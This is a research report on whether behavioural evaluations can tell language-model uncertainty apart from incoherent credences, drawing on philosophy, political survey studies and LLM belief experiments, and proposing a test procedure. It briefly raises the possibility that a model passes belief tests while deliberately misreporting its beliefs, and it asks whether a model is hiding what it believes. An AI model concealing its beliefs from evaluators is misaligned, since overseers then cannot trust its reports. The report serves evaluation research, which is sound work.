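In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone who applies this rule to each bet alone will reject both, because each has a lowest expected value of −$5, but someone who applies it to the two bets as a package will accept them, because the package is worth $5 at worst. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a person who knows that both bets will be offered should evaluate each choice separately or the whole course of action. It is hard to see why that person should ignore the second bet when deciding on the first, but Elga can still ask why they should stick to their plan later.

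Even if Elga is right, his conclusion is about perfectly rational agents. He accepts in a footnote that his arguments don't count against theories of how less-than-ideal agents with imprecise probabilities should act. Real people could therefore have imprecise credences, and so could language models, if they have credences at all.

A person whose credence in a claim is a range from 0.2 to 0.8 may answer "I don't know" to both the claim and its negation, just as someone with a credence of 0.5 would. But for the person at 0.5, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true is worth buying for 49p, while the person with the range may decline it at 49p, 40p or 30p.

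A person whose beliefs are represented by a set of credence functions may, if made to give a number, answer 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. The two credences add up to 1 within each function, but the person may have taken the numbers from different functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that a range leaves out information in the set, and this link between the claim and its negation is an example. If the person picks a function at random for each reply, the conflict will average out over many repeats and look like noise. If they always report the top of the range, they will answer 0.8 to both every time, which looks like persistent incoherence.

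### Suspended judgement

*Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) argues that being agnostic takes more than having no belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it. Having thought about the question isn't enough either. Someone who starts to consider whether Friedman's mother served on a jury in 1970, then forgets about it when the plumber arrives, hasn't suspended judgement.

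Friedman concludes that suspended judgement is, or involves, an attitude that expresses indecision about what is true. Refusing to form a belief is not enough. A person who is terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see, but they are avoiding the thought and have no view on whether the evidence settles the matter. Likewise, a model's refusal under a safety rule isn't a sign of agnosticism.

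An agnostic can lean to one side, so suspending judgement does not require a credence of 0.5. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) gives the example of a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A ticket holder's credence that they will win should be slightly above 0.5, but they should still suspend judgement.

Perhaps suspension is a band of credences around 0.5. Del Rio sets out Friedman's argument against this, which starts from unrelated claims that we have no evidence about. Suppose there are ten. It seems reasonable to suspend judgement on each of them, on whether all ten are true, and on whether at least one is true. But if each has a credence of 0.5, then

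$$P(\text{all ten}) = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001 \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$$

With enough claims, these two credences will fall outside any band for suspension that stops short of 0 and 1. If the band covers everything between 0 and 1, belief requires certainty, which del Rio thinks is too demanding. It seems reasonable to believe that ticket 635,782 in a million-ticket raffle will lose, even though the credence is 0.999999 rather than 1. He argues that accounts based on imprecise credence also fail, because some don't allow suspension where it is reasonable and others rule out comparisons of confidence that people can plainly make.

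The weakest step is the claim that we may suspend judgement on whether all ten are true. If ten fair coins have landed out of sight, we should be confident that they aren't all heads. Friedman could reply that we know the chances for coins, whereas we have no evidence about the ten claims. However, anyone who gives each claim a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent must give a credence of 1 in 1,024 to all ten being true, the same as for ten heads.

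If Friedman is right, a person may answer "I don't know" to each of the ten claims, to "all ten are true" and to "at least one is true". But if someone answers according to a threshold of 0.8, their credence in each claim is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the claims are independent, they should answer the last two differently. Their credence that all ten are true is at most 0.11, so they should answer "no", and their credence that at least one is true is at least 0.89, so they should answer "yes". An evaluator who assumed this threshold would therefore record a person who answered "I don't know" to all twelve as incoherent.

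If suspension is an attitude of its own, as Friedman argues, a person could also believe a claim and be agnostic about it at the same time. Friedman considers this conflict irrational but possible. Such a person might answer "yes" on one occasion and "I don't know" on another, and an evaluator could easily mistake this pattern for a credence that fluctuates around the threshold.

In later work, Friedman describes suspended judgement as "in effect, a questioning attitude". *Being neutral* instead distinguishes agnosticism, inquiry and suspension, and treats only agnosticism as an attitude of the same kind as belief. Someone who expects decisive evidence tomorrow, for example, may decline to answer today because it makes sense to wait, even if they already lean strongly to one side.

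### Fragmented belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

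Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decision. They represent one mind as a family of credence functions, each tied to a "choice condition", the kind of situation in which the person uses that function. Andy Egan, in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), describes this model as a set of pairs, each consisting of a choice condition and a credence function.

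*Fragmentation and Information Access* applies the same idea to information with an "access table", which lists what information a person has available for each purpose. Someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt", even though they understand "dreamt" whenever they read it. The word is available to them for reading but not for solving the puzzle. This is hard to describe with a model of the mind that has a single store of information, because the word is either in the store or not.

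A fragmented person answers consistently within each situation but gives conflicting answers across situations. Model B in the earlier example did the same when its date for the bridge depended on the language of the question. If an evaluator pools answers from different situations, the person will look uncertain.

Fragmentation and imprecise credence can start from the same set of probability functions. Suppose one function gives the claim "this bridge opened before 1900" a credence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A person with an imprecise credence consults both, sees that they differ, and answers "I don't know". A fragmented person consults whichever function fits the situation, so they answer "yes" in some situations and "no" in others. In an evaluation, the first person would give non-answers and the second would confidently contradict themselves.

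Each fragment of the fragmented person obeys the rules of probability, but the person as a whole is incoherent because no single state of belief could produce all the answers. A bettor could exploit someone who values a £1 ticket at 30p at home and 80p at work by buying the ticket from them at home and selling it back at work, for a certain profit of 50p.

The main risk is that this explanation can fit any set of contradictions if evaluators may add a new fragment for every answer. Elga and Rayo limit this by assuming local coherence, which guarantees that successive batches of "obvious" logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. Evaluators could also specify the situations in advance.

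Fragmentation also predicts that conflicts will shrink when related questions come up together, as they did for Lewis. Andrews and Sarkar's single-prompt test, which removed nearly all of one model's incoherence, fits this prediction. But a model with its earlier numbers in context may adjust the later ones to match. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of why people can't always use what they believe, which is that they have difficulty processing a single body of beliefs. If that is the difficulty, extra time should help even when the situation stays the same.

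### Incomplete preference

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop. He struggled to choose between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor consider the two equally good.

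In 2006, the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to distinguish indecision from indifference. If a person is indifferent between two options, the options should be interchangeable whatever else is available. Suppose the shop adds a £5 voucher to encyclopedia A. A customer who was indifferent between A and B will now choose A. An undecided customer will prefer A with the voucher to A alone, but may still be unable to choose between A with the voucher and B.

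This is the same pattern as declining a £1 ticket at 50p and again at 40p, because an imprecise credence produces incomplete preferences between bets. Slightly improving one option can therefore distinguish indecision from an even balance, but it can't show whether the indecision is about facts or values, since the undecided customer could know everything about both encyclopedias.

Forcing the customer to choose can produce a contradiction. They might pick A over B on one visit, then B over A plus the voucher on another. Since they also prefer A plus the voucher to A alone, their choices form a cycle. Someone who saw only the choices would call the customer irrational, even though their only clear preference was for having the voucher with A and both choices involving B were arbitrary.

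### Does the freedom to defer make choices more consistent?

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with two experiments at the University of St Andrews. They used five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now". Afterwards, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen.

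Winners who had deferred on the drawn menu lost £1 of a £7 payment in the first experiment and £0.50 of an £8 payment in the second. Those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 and £6 respectively. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before the final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. Participants in the second experiment couldn't try the headsets, but they deferred about as often.

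The researchers counted a participant as consistent if their choices never reversed or went in a circle. They also used a questionnaire to measure how indecisive each participant was. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the freedom to defer made no difference:

| Participants | Consistent when forced to choose | Consistent when free to defer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% (41 of 75) | 69% (59 of 86) | 0.075 |
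| Second experiment | 60% (32 of 53) | 74% (50 of 68) | 0.170 |
| Both experiments | 57% (73 of 128) | 71% (109 of 154) | 0.018 |
| Most decisive third | 70% (28 of 40) | 72% (41 of 57) | 1.00 |
| Most indecisive third | 47% (23 of 49) | 78% (38 of 49) | 0.003 |

Nearly all of the gap is among the indecisive participants, as we would expect if people pick arbitrarily when forced to choose. But people who defer also make fewer choices, which gives them fewer chances to contradict themselves. About a third of the free group deferred at least once, and these participants deferred on an average of about 12 of the 26 menus.

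Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would pass the consistency test on the same menus. That share is almost zero in the forced group and about 10% in the free group. The correction reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4, and they report no significance test for the remaining gap. They also don't apply the correction to the comparison of indecisive participants, who are the most likely to have skipped menus.

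Other results also make the effect look less certain. Participants in the forced group became more consistent as they went on, and the gap fell to 8 points when the researchers excluded everyone's first five decisions. In a third experiment, with pairs of money lotteries, the forced and free groups didn't differ significantly overall. But within the free group, people who deferred were more consistent than those who didn't.

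The researchers also compared two models of the participants who deferred. In one, a person has complete preferences and always chooses the best option. In the other, preferences are incomplete, and the person chooses only if one option beats all the rest. The second model fitted 81% of these participants better, but the first predicts no deferrals, so every deferral counted against it. The second model's perfect fit for 30% of them is stronger evidence. One participant preferred two of the headsets to two others, deferred when offered the top two, and deferred again when offered all four. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the participants' preferences were incomplete.

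The forced group's position was much like that of a language model in a forced rerun. If a model behaves like the indecisive participants, some of the contradictions in its forced answers will come from arbitrary picks rather than conflicting credences. Repeating the questions would help distinguish the two, because arbitrary picks should vary from run to run unless the model has a fixed way of breaking ties, such as always choosing the first option.

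## Can behaviour alone tell uncertainty from incoherence?

An evaluator can repeat and reword questions to find out which of a model's answers vary and which conflicts persist. The cause of a conflict is harder to identify. The model's credences may be incoherent, or they may be coherent but badly reported. To tell which, an evaluator who sees only the replies has to assume something about how beliefs lead to replies. Researchers have faced this problem with people's preferences and opinions, and more recently with language models. Much of their disagreement is about which assumption to make.

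### Why behaviour does not fix preferences

If a shopper buys tea rather than coffee at the same price, we infer that they prefer tea. This assumes that the shopper is reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent in three parts:

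- The policy is what the agent does in every situation.
- The reward function represents the agent's preferences, by giving a value to each action in each situation.
- The planner turns the reward function into the policy. It includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

The observer sees the policy and wants to know the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help. Their argument then has four steps:

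1. Every reward function is compatible with every policy. A planner that buys tea whatever the shopper wants will produce the same purchases if the shopper prefers tea, prefers coffee or doesn't care.
2. The observer might therefore look for the simplest explanation, meaning the planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can describe. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
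3. Some absurd explanations are almost that simple. The shopper may want nothing and follow the policy anyway. They may be perfectly rational and want only to do whatever they in fact do. Or they may want to avoid everything they do and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. Each of these adds only a few lines to a program that describes the policy.
4. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. If the shopper likes tea and usually chooses well, the opposite is that they dislike tea and usually choose badly.

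The proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Someone could design a language that made any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives the observer little reason to prefer the sensible explanation, since the absurd ones are close to the minimum complexity.

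A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. Preferences matter for more than prediction. For example, a robot that fetches drinks for the shopper has to know whether the shopper likes tea. If it makes no assumptions about the shopper's rationality, it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

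Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share such assumptions.

### How far the argument applies to beliefs

The argument carries over if we replace the reward function with a set of credences, and the planner with a rule for turning credences into replies. Suppose a model outputs "I don't know" when asked about the claim "this bridge opened before 1900", and again when asked about its negation. At least four explanations fit:

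| Credences in the claim and its negation | Rule for replying | Cause of the non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Answer only if the credence is at least 0.8 | Uncertainty |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Decline if both sides seem right | Incoherence |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Decline all questions about infrastructure | Policy |
| None | Output "I don't know" to any question in this form | Habit from training |

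All four models would give the same replies however often the evaluator repeated the questions. Asking for probabilities or offering bets might draw different responses from them, but the rule that turns a model's credences into replies can also affect those responses. If a model reports 0.8 for the claim and 0.8 for its negation, its credences may be 0.8 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.5 with a rule that adds 0.3 for whichever statement the question mentions.

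Reversing an explanation causes fewer problems for credences than for preferences. If a model that always reports the opposite of its credences gives 0.8 to both a claim and its negation, its credences are 0.2 and 0.2, which are just as incoherent. If it reports 0.5 for both, its credences are also 0.5. An evaluator could therefore correctly judge that a model is incoherent even while being wrong about which side it favours.

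The argument also assumes that the observer knows everything the agent will do, which no evaluator does. Evaluators have to predict replies they haven't seen, and an explanation in terms of credences can fail to predict them. Testing predictions can't separate explanations that predict the same replies in every possible case, but it can eliminate many others. The argument also doesn't affect claims about the replies themselves, such as the claim that reports of 0.8 and 0.8 conflict, whatever produced them.

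### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute beliefs to anyone without assuming that they are largely coherent. He considered how we might interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. We could work out what their sentences mean if we knew what they believe, or the reverse, but at first we know neither. We therefore have to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Davidson thought that if we could find no largely coherent pattern in what someone said and did, we would have no grounds for thinking that they had beliefs.

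This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it rules out the possibility that a model believes the opposite of everything it outputs. But an evaluator who adopts it will tend to explain conflicts as noise or bad reporting, so a finding that the model is mostly coherent will come partly from the method. The assumption also limits how incoherent a model can be. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in both a claim about one bridge and its negation, those credences can count as incoherent because its other answers about bridges fit together. If almost all of its answers about bridges conflicted, Davidson's view would suggest that it has no beliefs about bridges, rather than very incoherent ones.

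Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a similar view, called interpretationism, from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If interpretationism is right, behaviour can in principle settle what a model believes, because having a belief consists in behaving in a way that fits it. If beliefs are instead particular states inside a system, two models could behave identically and have different beliefs. No behavioural experiment can decide between these two views.

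### When voters change their answers

Political scientists had an earlier version of this dispute. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same group of Americans the same questions about public policy. Answers given two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of the debate.

Philip Converse, who analysed these surveys in 1964, doubted that so many people had changed their minds. The totals on each side hardly moved, so the conversions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. People's answers were also about as similar four years apart as two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and picked an answer more or less at random, either to hide this or to be helpful to the interviewer. On a question about the roles of government and private business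 in housing and electric power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model with just two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. In the most extreme case, his interpretation implied that up to 80% of people had no real position.

Achen (1975) applied a different model to the same surveys in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions. In this model, people have real opinions, but a vague question with a few fixed answers doesn't capture them exactly, so their replies vary around their actual opinions.

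A simplified example shows how both readings can fit. Suppose that a survey asks a yes-or-no question and that the two sides are equally common. On a reading like Converse's, 40% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 60% toss a mental coin each time. On a reading like Achen's, everyone has a fixed opinion, but each reply has an 18.4% chance of landing on the wrong side. The expected results are:

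| Result | 40% fixed, 60% random | Everyone fixed, 18.4% error |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in any two interviews | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in all three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| Of those who switched between the first two interviews, share who repeat the second answer in the third | 50% | 50% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |

Three interviews can't distinguish the two readings at all in this example. Under both readings, people who changed sides look random afterwards, even though looking random was one of Converse's main tests for people without opinions. A fourth interview helps by only three percentage points.

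Unlike a person, a language model can be asked the same question 20 times with no memory of the earlier answers. If the people in the example could also forget, 20 interviews would easily separate the two readings. On the first, 40% would give the same answer every time and each of the others would split their answers roughly evenly. On the second, nearly everyone would split about 16 to 4. But repeating the question doesn't show why someone's answers split evenly. Someone who answers "yes" ten times and "no" ten times may have no opinion, or may have firm opinions about two different things that the question could mean.

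Each interpretation of the surveys relied on an assumption that the answers couldn't establish. Converse's two-group model assumed that people either had fixed opinions or answered at random. Smith objects that opinions vary by degree, from firm views to weak or confused ones, and that both camps defined their terms in ways that could decide the conclusion in advance.

Achen had to assume that the size of the random error stayed the same between interviews. He acknowledged that this probably wasn't quite true, since someone who strongly agrees can err only towards the middle of the scale. But his results hardly changed when he merged the answers into three categories, which should have made the problem worse. His more important assumption was that the randomness came from the questions. In support, he found that the amount of randomness differed little between kinds of people, as we would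 expect if everyone was struggling with the same vague wording.

Later studies of whether well-informed people give more stable answers had mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argue that most of them measured the wrong kind of knowledge. They looked instead at whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. In an American survey from 1972 and 1976, they combined four questions about economic policy into one score and compared each person's scores in the two years:

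| Group | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth in general political knowledge | 0.57 |
| Highest fifth in general political knowledge | 0.67 |
| Placed the candidates correctly on none of the four issues | 0.36 |
| Placed the candidates correctly on all four issues | 0.88 |

Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions and that only about 20–40% of Americans have stable views on many issues. This is the best evidence here for Converse's side, because some people answered the same questions much more consistently than others. But this holds only if the questions were equally clear to both groups. A question about guaranteed jobs may be vague only to someone who hasn't followed the political argument about it. Freeder and colleagues also point out that people who know their party's position may repeat it when asked, so a stable answer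 doesn't prove that someone had an opinion beforehand.

They also point out that averaging several answers reduces random variation from any source, so an improvement after averaging doesn't show that the measurement was at fault. This applies directly to language models. Potash subtracts the variation between wordings to estimate persistent incoherence, but that variation could come from the questions or from unstable credences. Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggested a source of variation that is neither clearly a fault in the questions nor clearly an unstable credence. In their account, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. Someone like this may be uncertain overall but give a definite answer each time.

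The surveys also included people who declined to answer. Converse grouped them with those who answered at random, on the view that both lacked an opinion but only those who said "don't know" admitted it. Smith reports a 1978 experiment in which 4.7% of people replied "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered "don't know" as an option. Smith takes such results as evidence that ordinary surveys underestimate how many people have no opinion. Ling and colleagues found a similar rise when they offered "Unknown" to language models, but concluded that the models were withholding answers they could have given. These conclusions are almost opposites, and the rise in non-answers is compatible with both. Ling and colleagues supported theirs by using puzzles with correct answers and a rerun in which the models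 had to answer. Surveys of political opinion can't be checked in the same way, because an opinion has no correct answer.

### Predicting many replies from one belief

Smolin and Wilder don't try to find out what a belief really is. They ask whether an observer can predict a model's replies by supposing that it has one. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

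- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given their age, weight, medical history and similar facts
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a party game in which players have secret roles
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Each model received 16 separate prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for one of five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, one prompt might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another would state that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, and the third would offer a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. Someone who wants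 the best average result would make the same decision in all three.

The researchers then represented the model's belief about each case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of "yes" is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a_j + b_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b_j > 0$$

Here *a* sets how high the belief must be before the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no", and *b* sets how sharply the chance of "yes" changes around that point. If *a* is 3.3 and *b* is 3, the two answers are equally likely at a belief of 0.25. The chance of "yes" is about 4% at a belief of 0.1 and 89% at 0.4. Stated probabilities vary randomly around *z*.

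The restrictions in this formula make the test informative. Without them, a single number could encode any behaviour, for instance by listing the 16 replies in its first 16 decimal places. The formula prevents this because a higher belief must always make "yes" more likely, and because the replies about a case can be related only through *z*. If a model recommended screening mainly for the patients it rated least likely to be ill, for example, the formula would predict its decisions badly. But each decision has its own *a* and *b*, so the formula doesn't require a model to follow the threshold in the prompt.

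To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. Letting each case have two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

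The results for the best models also held in a stricter test, which used one *a* and one *b* for all decisions and added to the formula the threshold that each prompt stated or implied. The researchers fitted this version to two of the areas and two of the three ways of framing a decision, then predicted decisions in the remaining area and framing. Their success is harder to explain as a separate habit for each kind of prompt. For these models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other replies combined. Asking for a number therefore seems a reasonable shortcut, at least on questions like these.

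The method can also show that some apparent contradictions come from the rule a model uses to turn its beliefs into replies. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. If it consistently accepts such bets only above about 65%, one belief and a cautious betting rule explain both replies. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This difference was largely absent in the strongest models.

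In this framework, a model's replies about a case fit a middling value of *z* if it is uncertain, and fit no value well if it is incoherent. Smolin and Wilder report how well the predictions worked for each model and area, rather than for individual cases, so their results don't show which cases involved uncertainty and which involved incoherence.

Uncertainty could even lower their scores without any incoherence. Concordance depends on how well the predictions rank different cases, and ranking is hard when a model's beliefs about the cases are nearly the same. For example, a model that can't tell the patients apart might give all of them a credence between 0.48 and 0.52. Its beliefs would be coherent, but it would get a low score because small random variations in its replies would be much larger than the differences between patients. Weaker models may therefore have scored badly partly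 because they were uncertain about everything.

### What the prediction test leaves out

All 16 prompts about a patient concern the claim that the patient has kidney disease, and the model is never asked for the probability that the patient doesn't have it. A model with a credence of 0.8 in the claim and 0.8 in its negation could state 80%, recommend screening at every threshold and accept every bet, so its replies would fit a *z* of 0.8 very well. High concordance therefore shows that a model's replies about one claim agree with each other, but not that its probabilities for different claims obey the rules of probability.

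The models also had no way to decline to answer. They could choose "Decline the bet", but that is a decision about the bet and scores 0 points whatever the truth is. The researchers dropped a case if any of a model's 16 replies to it didn't fit the required format, so any case with a non-answer would have been excluded. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63.0% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

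It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of the same model can therefore contradict each other even if each is coherent given its own reasoning. An evaluator who treats the model as one believer will call this instability or incoherence, while one who treats each run as a separate believer may find nothing wrong.

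### Comparing stated beliefs with choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) include an option to decline. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. In one request, they asked for the probability of a condition. In another, they asked whether the model felt able to make a diagnosis and which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

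They then ran two tests of whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the action. First, the probability should contain everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

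All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, although the failures were often small. Adding the action to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5–6% for the other models. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama clearly failed on the fever cases.

A model with coherent credences can still fail the first test. It might have credences of 0.26 and 0.34 for two patients and report both as 30%, but use the exact figures when it chooses. Random variation between the two requests would have a similar effect, because the stated number would then only approximate what the model's reasoning usually supports. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by treating every reply, including the stated probability, as noisy evidence of the model's belief.

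Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that stated random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first test, so they need the second. They also prove that if evaluators see only the replies and assume nothing specific about what the model values, these two tests cover everything they can check about a stated belief. A model that passes both is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a roughly rational agent that holds the belief. Yamin and colleagues describe this as closer to failing to disprove the belief than to proving it, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

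Even this result depends on an assumption about preferences. If a model diagnoses heart disease more readily in older patients, it may assign the disease a higher probability in them, or it may give more weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis in them. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation can distinguish these explanations. They rule out the second by assuming that the model's preferences depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Yamin and colleagues state it openly.

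Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, the rule behind Potash's residual. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models whose choices closely matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this test. A model can therefore act in line with each probability it states even when those probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

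The option to defer could help explain why a model declines to answer, because the model also states a probability and makes a forced choice for the same case. If it defers mostly when its stated probability is near the middle, uncertainty is a good explanation. If it defers when that probability is 95%, the evaluator should look for a rule, serious consequences for error or a conflict with other answers. In the main results, deferring is one of three actions, and these explanations aren't examined separately.

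### Would looking inside the model help?

As well as a model's behaviour, researchers can examine the numbers it computes before it replies. Wagner did this with a probe for answerability, and Ling and colleagues did it layer by layer.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about people it doesn't know. The researchers found internal features that promote declining and are active by default. When a prompt contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, features that respond to known names suppress these default features, and the model answers. An invented name doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model declines. By altering these features, the researchers could make the model invent facts about a person who didn't exist.

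If this account is right, a model can output "I don't know" without comparing possible answers. It declines because it doesn't recognise a name, which is a lack of knowledge but doesn't involve a middling credence in any answer. An evaluator who saw only the reply couldn't distinguish this model from one that had compared several answers and wasn't confident in any of them. The evidence covers one model and a narrow kind of question, and it doesn't show what happens inside a model that has two conflicting answers.

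Probes that aim to read beliefs directly also need assumptions. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually train a probe on statements already labelled true or false. The labels come from outside the model, so the probe may find whatever internal pattern best matches them, whether or not the model uses that pattern as a belief.

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two well-known probing methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that worked on ordinary statements often failed on the same statements with "not" added. This matters because a probe that treats a claim and its negation as equally true could make a coherent model look incoherent.

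One of the two methods, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It searches for an internal pattern that gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann object that properties other than truth, such as being believed by most people, would often fit this description too. A more basic problem for measuring incoherence is that the method selects the pattern for being coherent. If a model's real credences in a claim and its negation were 0.8 and 0.8, the search would tend to pass over them in favour of a pattern whose values added up to 1.

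Internal evidence can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, especially when researchers change an internal state and see the replies change predictably. But researchers have to decide which internal state counts as the model's credence, usually by checking how well the state matches the model's behaviour or the facts.

### Which conclusions need which assumptions

How much an evaluator can conclude from behaviour depends on how far the conclusion goes beyond the replies:

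| Question | Useful behavioural evidence | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|
| Do the replies vary or conflict persistently? | Repeats and rewordings of each question | The model and its settings stay the same, and the rewordings mean the same thing |
| Is the model uncertain about this claim? | Probabilities and choices that fit one middling credence | A higher credence always makes "yes" more likely |
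| Are its credences in related claims incoherent? | Persistent conflicts between a claim, its negation and its combinations with other claims | The model turns credences into replies in the same way for every question |
| Does it have coherent credences that it reports badly? | Conflicts that one fixed distortion explains, including on new questions | The evaluator specifies the possible distortions in advance |
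| Does it have incoherent beliefs or none at all? | None that would settle it | A view about what beliefs are |
| Is it hiding what it believes? | Clumsy concealment may leave inconsistencies | The model isn't capable of concealing its beliefs consistently |

Separating uncertainty from incoherence depends mostly on the assumption that a model turns credences into replies in the same way for every question. Evaluators can partly test this assumption by asking the model questions whose probabilities they know, such as draws from a described bag of coloured balls, and checking whether it reports accurate probabilities for both claims and their negations. If it does, a general tendency to overrate whatever the question mentions becomes a poor explanation for conflicting replies elsewhere. The model might still have that tendency only on questions where it has little information, which are the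 questions it is most likely to decline.

Imprecise and fragmented beliefs are harder to identify because both allow a model to use different credences on different occasions. An evaluator who doesn't specify those occasions in advance can explain any set of replies as fragmentation, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's unrestricted planners can fit any behaviour.

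## How could an evaluation report the two separately?

An evaluation can report uncertainty and incoherence separately if it collects several replies to each question and doesn't merge its categories. Each step in the procedure below has a precedent in the studies above, but none of those studies combined all the steps. The combination and the cut-offs are this report's suggestions.

### The procedure

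Suppose a test has 100 claims with known answers, such as "this bridge opened before 1900". The model can accept each claim, reject it or decline to answer.

1. Label the replies. A judge model marks each one as an answer, an abstention, a refusal or an evasion. An evasion discusses the subject without taking a position or admitting ignorance.
2. Repeat every question 20 times, using four wordings with five runs each. If at least 16 of the 20 replies are abstentions, the model declines steadily.
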